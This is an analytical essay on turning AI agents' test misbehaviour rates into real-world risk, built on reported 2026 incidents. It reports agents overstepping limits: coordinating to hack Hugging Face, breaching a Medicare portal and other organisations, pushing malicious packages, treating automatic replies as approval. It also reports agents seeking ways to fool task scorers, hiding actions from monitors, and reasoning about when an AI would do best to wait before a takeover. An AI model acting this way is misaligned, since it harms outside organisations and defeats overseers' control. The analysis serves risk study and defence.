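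Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

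The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must typically have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of these tests also counted only one exact sentence as a bad answer, which made the probabilities easy to compute but very small.

The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that a developer might give the model. In this test, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

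They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later questions would resemble the tested ones. Attackers who adapt their questions and customers who find new uses for a model both break that assumption. Applying the method to agents would also be expensive. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $40 million at $400 a run.

An error-prone checker can make a rare behaviour look common. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, 100 times each without changing the wording. A check for standard refusal phrases suggested that the model had complied with all 50 at least once, but a stricter check by another language model found that it had complied with only 25.

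### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based it on six days at OpenAI's offices.

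On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. That evening one agent opened a channel through which the others could exchange messages, and within a few hours more than 50 were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and gave agents access to some of the company's servers.

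If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the attackers made up roughly 1% to 4% of the fleet. But of the 533 agents active on the channel when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. An agent's chance of taking part therefore seems to have depended mostly on whether it had found the channel. The 700 attackers' actions are better understood as one episode with a shared cause than as separate events, which is how the retry formula would treat them.

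One agent acting on its own initiative was enough to start the channel. Another agent had opened a different channel about five hours earlier, but the agents used it much less. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using such channels during training since May.

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

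Despite this communication, by 13 July the agents had not found the general method they were seeking for fooling the software that scored their tasks. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped or distracted them. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts.

### AISI's 122 runs

The unauthorised actions in AISI's security challenge, which happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, were clustered too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 of them in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

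The figures imply that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an unauthorised action, compared with 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and about 0.1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models' results would still be consistent with a combined rate of up to about 7%.

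The runs were not independent, however, so even these wide intervals are too narrow. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An agent can therefore help later ones by leaving things where they will look, even if nobody has given them a way to communicate.

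The runs also shared conditions that made trouble more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI accepts this as a possible cause. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

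### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later built a simulation based on that summer's incidents and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before OpenAI released it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The filters were off, and nothing left the simulation.

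If the runs were independent, nine of them would give Astra a 95% chance of at least one completed attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol would need 47. But the test measures ability as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks because it was less inclined to try, or because it tried and failed.

Several features of the test affect how to read the 29.2%. Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it started, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, so the rate applies to an agent that already knows the ordinary routes have failed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A person might have refused, but an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions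 to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might be more willing to do harm it thinks is imaginary, or more careful if it suspects a test.

### From a test rate to ordinary use

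Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the conditions and on what the researchers count. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to achieve the task's goal. Anthropic built a simulation of an incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site during a test. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

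| Model | Conditions | What counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's cybersecurity tests | Attempted cheating | 12.6% | Axios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Live internet, July | Unauthorised action against outsiders | 3% | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation, September | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | Help Net Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Live internet, July | Unauthorised action against outsiders | 21% | AISI |
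| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's simulation | Severely harmful action | about 80% | Anthropic |

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found four incidents involving seven runs, or about 1 run in 69 million. An earlier search had found six of those runs among only about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. That rate is nearly 3,000 times higher, mainly because the two searches covered different sets of transcripts.

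These incidents were also clustered. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, with internet access left open by mistake, and four of the seven runs attacked the same target. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, so the shared cause here was the faulty test setup.

To apply a test rate to ordinary use, one also needs to know how often similar situations arise there. Let s be the share of ordinary runs that resemble the test, r the rate in the test, and b the share of harmful acts that safeguards stop. Then:

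rate in ordinary use = s × r × (1 − b)

Suppose s, the share of ordinary runs that resemble the Astra test, is 1 in 100,000. With r at 29.2% and no safeguards, about 1 run in 340,000 would include a completed attack. A fleet making a million runs a day would have about three completed attacks a day. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would reduce that to about one every five weeks. But the value of s is a guess, and if it were 100 times smaller, the fleet with safeguards would have about one attack every nine years.

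AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour in its live-internet runs is outside tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. The high rates in these tests therefore don't mean that the same model would attack outsiders in a fifth or a third of a business's runs. The comparison between models is more informative. AISI found a much higher rate for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation, and a fleet that switched from Sol to Astra could see a similar increase wherever the same conditions arose.

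The safeguards may also fail in the same runs where the model misbehaves. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they were also misled by the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. If safeguards fail this way, multiplying by 1 − b, as the formula does, would make ordinary use look safer than it is.

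## Failed attempts that are noticed

A failed attempt can leave a trace, such as an entry in a log or a complaint from a customer. If defenders act on a trace in time, the agent never gets its remaining attempts.

The attacker is then in a race. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance s, the defenders catch and stop the attacker with chance d, and otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Let W be the chance that success comes first. Either the first attempt succeeds, or, with chance 1 − s − d, the attacker is back at the start with the same prospects. So W = s + (1 − s − d) × W, which gives:

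chance that success comes first = s / (s + d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (s) and a 10% chance of failing and being noticed (d), and being noticed ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 9%, however many attempts they plan. Thirty attempts already give 8.8%. The retry formula, which ignores detection, gives over 99.99% for a thousand attempts.

The attacker's overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of d to s. If the defenders stop the attacker as often as he succeeds, that chance is 50%, whether both rates are 1% or 10%. Detection therefore protects best against weak agents. If d stays at 10% and a better model raises s from 1% to 10%, the attacker's chance rises from 9% to 50%. At s = 30%, it is 75%.

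### The delay before anyone acts

The formula assumes that the defenders stop the attacker the moment they notice him. In practice someone has to read the alert, decide that it is serious and find out what to switch off, and the agent can keep trying in the meantime. Suppose that k more attempts run before anyone acts. The defenders notice first with chance d/(s + d), and all k of the extra attempts then fail with chance (1 − s)^k, so:

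chance of at least one success = 1 − [d / (s + d)] × (1 − s)^k

With s = 1%, d = 10% and k = 100, the chance is 67%. The table keeps s at 1% and varies d and k.

| Chance of noticing each attempt (d) | No delay | 10 more attempts | 100 more attempts | 300 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 55% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | 2% | 11% | 64% | 95% |
| 99% (every failure) | 1% | 10% | 64% | 95% |

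Noticing failed attempts helps less when the response is slow. Noticing every failure instead of one in ten cuts the attacker's chance of success from 9% to 1% if the response is immediate, but only from 67% to 64% if a hundred more attempts run first.

The number of extra attempts, k, depends on how many agents are running. If m agents each take L hours per attempt and the response takes T hours, k is about m × T / L. If each attempt takes ten hours, as in AISI's simulated network attack, and the response takes a day, one agent gets about two more attempts, which leaves its chance of success at 11%. A hundred agents get about 240 more, and their combined chance is 92%.

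### What being stopped has to mean

The race also assumes that an attacker who is stopped is stopped for good. The police imprisoned the Brighton bomber, but the IRA could still send someone else. If blocking an agent ends only that run, its operator can start another, and the race begins again. With a 9% chance of success in each race, ten races give a 61% chance of at least one success. So d should count only the detections that end the whole series of attempts, for instance because the defenders repair the flaw or find the person responsible. This may make d much smaller than the share of attempts that set off an alarm.

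Averages are misleading here for the same reason as with success rates. Suppose half of all organisations stop an attacker on 20% of attempts and the other half never notice anything. The average is still 10%, but an attacker who picks an organisation at random and keeps trying has a 52% chance of succeeding, because the half that never notice will let him continue until he does.

Detection rates of this kind are hard to find for AI agents, but the dates of the 2026 incidents show how long the response can take.

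### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic started its review of about 141,000 test runs only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

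Anthropic acted quickly once it looked. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified all three breaches by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By then, the earliest breach was about three months old. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. It later found that the models had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often victims notice, but these cases suggest that d can be very low, even when the intruder makes little effort to hide.

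One of the models, an unreleased research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Thousands of organisations may therefore have had some trace of its activity. Anthropic learned of the breach from its own records.

The breach by Claude Mythos 5 shows that even a quick response can come too late to prevent harm. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems.

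If the 15 systems ran the package at a steady rate, one ran it every four minutes on average. Removing it after four minutes would still have left a 63% chance that at least one system had run it. PyPI would have had to act within about 12 seconds to bring that chance below 5%. The real pace may have been uneven. Still, an hour is a fast response by most organisations' standards.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first review had missed. They included a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone undiscovered in the company's files for at least six months.

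Searching for such cases takes a lot of work. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a second pass through those found nothing as serious that Anthropic didn't already know about. The seven runs behind the four breaches each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching at the time would have had hours to intervene.

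### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay followed a breach in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. The government at first dated the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

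The damage was small, but the response took far longer than the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
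| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at the agency noticing it | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| From noticing the email to confirming the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The sequence took 88 days, long enough for an agent to make about 211 ten-hour attempts one after another. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have had an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. As far as OpenAI could tell, the real agent did not keep trying, since its review found no sign that the agent had kept its access. But the portal's flaw remained unconfirmed throughout, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

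OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking is reasonable because, as the searches for software flaws showed, false reports waste the recipients' time. But a short warning that something might be wrong would have let the agency begin its own checks in August. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and confirming the flaw took another five days after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

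The agent's failed attempts had also left traces. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Each refusal blocked a request, but none led anyone to investigate. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

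The failed attempt at AIHW attracted even less attention. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's dealings with three other government websites, including AIHW's, were apparently "entirely normal" because it had reached only public information. But the documents released in November mention an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from AIHW. An organisation that judges an event by what data was taken will tend to record a failed attempt as ordinary traffic, so the next attempt, at a different agency, will look like the first.

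### Traces that nobody connects

ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI пытались получить данные о здравоохранении* (2026), a Russian report on findings by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says that more than a dozen OpenAI agents had mentioned AIHW over 300 times on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. The agents were looking for figures on spending on medicines in parts of the state of Victoria. Nobody has established whether they were connected to the Medicare breach, and their messages don't mention Medicare or Services Australia.

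The posts on DseWiki were hard to overlook. There were roughly 17,000 of them, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. They had little reason to suspect that the text concerned a health agency on the other side of the world. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only in September, after outside researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages.

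Those researchers think that OpenAI knew much earlier, because the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations with links to OpenAI visited the wiki. If so, the response stopped the activity on the wiki but did not help anyone else whose systems the agents had tried. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement covered by Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training, testing or use.

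AI companies have had similar incidents without learning of each other's in time. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* describes Google as at least the fourth major developer in 2026 to admit that a model had entered real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems during tests in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's summer reporting on three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. If the first laboratory had discovered its breach at once and told the others, they might have checked their own tests months sooner.

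Failures are much safer for an attacker when they are scattered across organisations. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and an organisation investigates anyone who fails ten times. An attacker who keeps to one organisation gets ten attempts and a 1% chance of success. If the attacker instead makes five attempts at each of 200 organisations, none investigates, and the chance of at least one success in the 1,000 attempts is 63%. As with correlated failure, this favours attackers who will accept any victim.

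If the organisations shared their records, they would reach ten failures almost immediately. But the records would also include innocent failures, such as customers forgetting their passwords. If each organisation has 1,000 of those a day, the shared list grows by 200,000 entries daily, and the attacker's few failures are easy to miss unless something marks them as having a common source. Different countries' laws and companies' reluctance to admit problems also make sharing harder. Even evidence that reaches the right authority may not be examined, as when Japanese police left samples untested after one of Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks.

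### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms have for years measured dwell time, the time between a human attacker entering a network and being discovered. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives a median of 14 days for the company's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans hired as IT workers under false identities.

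One agent making ten-hour attempts could complete 33 in 14 days and 292 in 122 days. At a 1% success rate per attempt, its chance of at least one success would be 28% after 14 days and 95% after 122 days. This applies to an intruder who is already inside and trying to get further, where failures should be easiest to notice.

Dwell times measure intrusions that succeeded, so they are indirect evidence about failed attempts. An organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder in its network is unlikely to notice a failed attempt any sooner. The figures come only from Mandiant's investigations. They leave out intrusions nobody has discovered, which would lengthen the measured delay, and those a company's own staff dealt with in an hour, which would shorten it.

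Traces of failed attempts also disappear before anyone looks for them. In cases involving the BRICKSTORM malware, intruders stayed for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time anyone looked, the record of how the intruder got in, and of any failed attempts before that, would usually have been gone for most of a year.

Defenders are improving on some measures. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself, compared with 43% in 2024. Outsiders alerted the organisation in another 34%, and the attackers themselves did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers told the victim first 44% of the time. The attackers' message counts as detection in the statistics, but it usually arrives after the damage.

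Defenders also have less time to respond. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to others, who do the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time between the first entry and this hand-off at more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. No security team can read an alert and act on it in 22 seconds, so it has to stop the second group after that group already has access. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups, which now prepare the second group's tools during the first break-in. He doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and most successful intrusions he saw still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

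## Attempts that cannot be made twice

Even if nobody catches an attacker, a failed attempt can make his next one less likely to work. In the simplest case, the defenders fix the flaw he used. Methods that relied on that flaw then no longer work, though he may still get in through another.

A failed attempt can also alert the defenders. A bank manager who has spotted one forged letter reads the next ones more carefully, including those with a different story, so methods the attacker hasn't tried yet also become less likely to work.

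The agent may also lose its access. Suppose it has a 20% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 5% chance of reaching the data it wants on each try. If the owners shut it out, it has to get in again first, so the chance of success on each new attempt drops from 5% to 1%.

### When each failure lowers the next chance

If the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures don't affect later attempts, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 99% of the time. If instead each failure halves the next attempt's chance, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, the chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which stays below 10% however long the attacker continues. The exact limit is 9.7%, and five attempts already give 9.4%.

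More generally, if the first attempt succeeds with chance p and each failure multiplies the next chance by r, where r is less than 1, then:

chance of at least one success ≤ p / (1 − r)

The table shows the exact chances for p = 5%.

| Each failure multiplies the next chance by | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 39% | 96% | 99% |
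| 0.9 | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Failures will probably stop an attacker only if each one greatly reduces the chance of later success. If each takes away only a hundredth of the remaining chance, the attacker will still probably succeed.

Even if the chance of success per attempt falls towards zero, the total chance over many attempts can still approach 100%. If the nth attempt has a chance of 5% divided by n, the sum of the chances grows without limit, so success is certain eventually. But it would take about 560,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success, so whether the total has a cap hardly matters in practice.

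In the METR example, repeated failures were only a sign that a task was hard, whereas here they make it harder.

A better model can cancel the effect. If each failure halves the chance of success and the attacker then switches to a model that doubles it, every attempt has the same 5% chance.

### Trying other victims

An attacker can often get around a warning by moving on to someone who hasn't heard it. If he has at most a 9.7% chance against any one victim, he has a 95% chance of at least one success against thirty victims who share no information. If every failure halved his chances against all of them, his chance of at least one success would be back below 10%.

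In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. If it succeeded in three, its success rate per target was about 10%, which may be good enough for a spy who would accept access to any of them.

All of the campaign's attempts also depended on accounts with one supplier, Anthropic, and spreading out the attempts could not remove that weakness. Anthropic closed the accounts when it found the campaign. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have this problem.

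Agents that nobody had told to attack outsiders have also reached many targets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found that the tactics used matched those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

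### The first critical try

The idea that some things have to go right the first time is central to a long-running dispute about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that humanity has to align a sufficiently powerful system on the "first critical try". In a 2022 list of dangers on MIRI's website, he thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as science usually does.

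Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument at length. If an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than people, turned against humanity and won, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. People can therefore learn only from experiments they survive, which means experiments on systems too weak to kill them. Any alignment method has to work on a powerful system after people have tested it only on weaker ones.

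A weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win, so it has a reason to behave well whatever it wants. Its good behavior therefore may not show how a stronger system would behave. Yudkowsky compares relying on such a test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion.

He also gives examples from engineering. NASA could not send a technician to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, so it built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. A system for correcting errors cannot fix an error that destroys the system itself. Another probe, Mars Observer, stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had built up over eleven months in zero gravity,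 conditions that tests on Earth could not have reproduced exactly.

These examples show that careful people can fail on a first attempt, but not how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that people landed on the moon on the first try, after learning enough from similar work with lower stakes. He adds that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching AI systems that attempt to take over. But he recognises that a core part of the worry is that such rehearsals may not be possible with AI.

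Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that the critical try has to succeed and that nothing learned beforehand helps. Yudkowsky rejects the second, and his defenders in the comments on his essay say the question is whether people can learn enough. Another commenter replies that this depends on how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones, and that the essay's arguments can't settle it. That seems right, since historical analogies can't show how well lessons transfer. The best evidence would come from seeing whether methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next.

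An alignment failure also might not be fatal. One commenter points out that a badly aligned system might cheat on its tasks without seeking power, and people would then survive to try again. Yudkowsky accepts that some mistakes would be survivable but insists that a severe enough one would not be. Carlsmith ties the critical try to the point, if it ever comes, at which AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. If people prevent any system or group of systems from reaching that point, there is no critical try in this sense.

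There may also be several critical tries, because a company that aligns one powerful system will go on to build another. If each new generation of systems had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, a hundred generations would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total would stay below 2%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that the risk from the nth generation has to shrink faster than 1/n to keep the total from growing to certainty. This is roughly correct for an endless series, but a risk of 1% divided by n adds up to only about 5% over a hundred generations.

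In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the comparison with rolling dice that have a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is compatible with the arithmetic, since the total risk depends on whether their choices lower the risk from one generation to the next.

### The mirror argument

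A system trying to take over might get only one try as well. If people noticed and stopped the attempt, they could shut the system down, retrain it and watch its successors more closely. A system that understood this would wait until it was confident of success.

Whether a system does better to wait depends on how long it will last. Suppose it would succeed 10% of the time today and 60% of the time in a year, and has an 80% chance of still being in operation then, with the same aims. Waiting gives it a 48% chance of success (0.8 × 0.6). But if developers will probably replace it, and it has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 6% chance and it does better to act now. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a system might not be able to wait long, unless it expected its successors to share its aims.

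The mirror argument offers some protection in the meantime, because systems that are unlikely to win have a reason not to try. But it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a system would take over if it could. If such a system would reveal itself in testing 90% of the time, clean tests should lower their estimate to 9%. If it would reveal itself only 2% of the time because it is waiting until it is likely to win, clean tests should lower the estimate only to 49%. The mirror argument therefore strengthens Yudkowsky's, even though the two seem to conflict.

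One reader of his essay asks whether the mirror argument means that the first takeover attempt would probably fail. Another answers that both sides in a war have only one try, and that a side only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent to win. So having only one try doesn't by itself determine the odds. The second reader also doubts that a failed takeover would prevent later ones for long. This is plausible, since another company's system could try after the first had been shut down, much as an attacker can move on to a new victim.

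The argument also assumes that the system weighs its chances carefully, and agents in 2026 often did not. In July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its test environment. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. These agents were trying to complete their tasks, not take over, so they are only indirect evidence. But a system this impulsive would give people warnings that a patient one would not.

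### Did failures change the conditions in 2026?

Whether a failed attempt prevents later ones depends on how people respond. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's response changed little at first. On 5 July, its security team closed a known opening after agents' activity had caused an outage. It later rebuilt the affected server, which also wiped the message board the agents had been using to share what they found. The cybersecurity tests resumed, and on 11 July agents began the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

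OpenAI's response to that attack went much further. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared.

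OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which is estimated to use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

These changes did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, and this time it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI was using repeated attempts for defence, since each success showed it a flaw to repair before another agent could exploit it.

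OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times reports that it barred internet access. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

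In terms of the falling-chance model, each repair removed some openings and left others. Two repairs followed by new escapes are too few to estimate r, but they are evidence against the idea that each failure halved the next chance. Cutting off the internet could be a much larger change, because it affects every attack that needs an outside connection. How much it helps will depend on whether the barrier holds and how long OpenAI keeps it.

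The delay to OpenAI's products was short. The company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The article, which draws on interviews by Axios, also reports that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

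On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, and he said that no incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research has continued.

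Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But it accepts that the company probably moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

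In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and he wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. Amodei also thinks companies need to slow down, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He describes six weeks as a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

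## One harmful event and a harmful state that must be kept going

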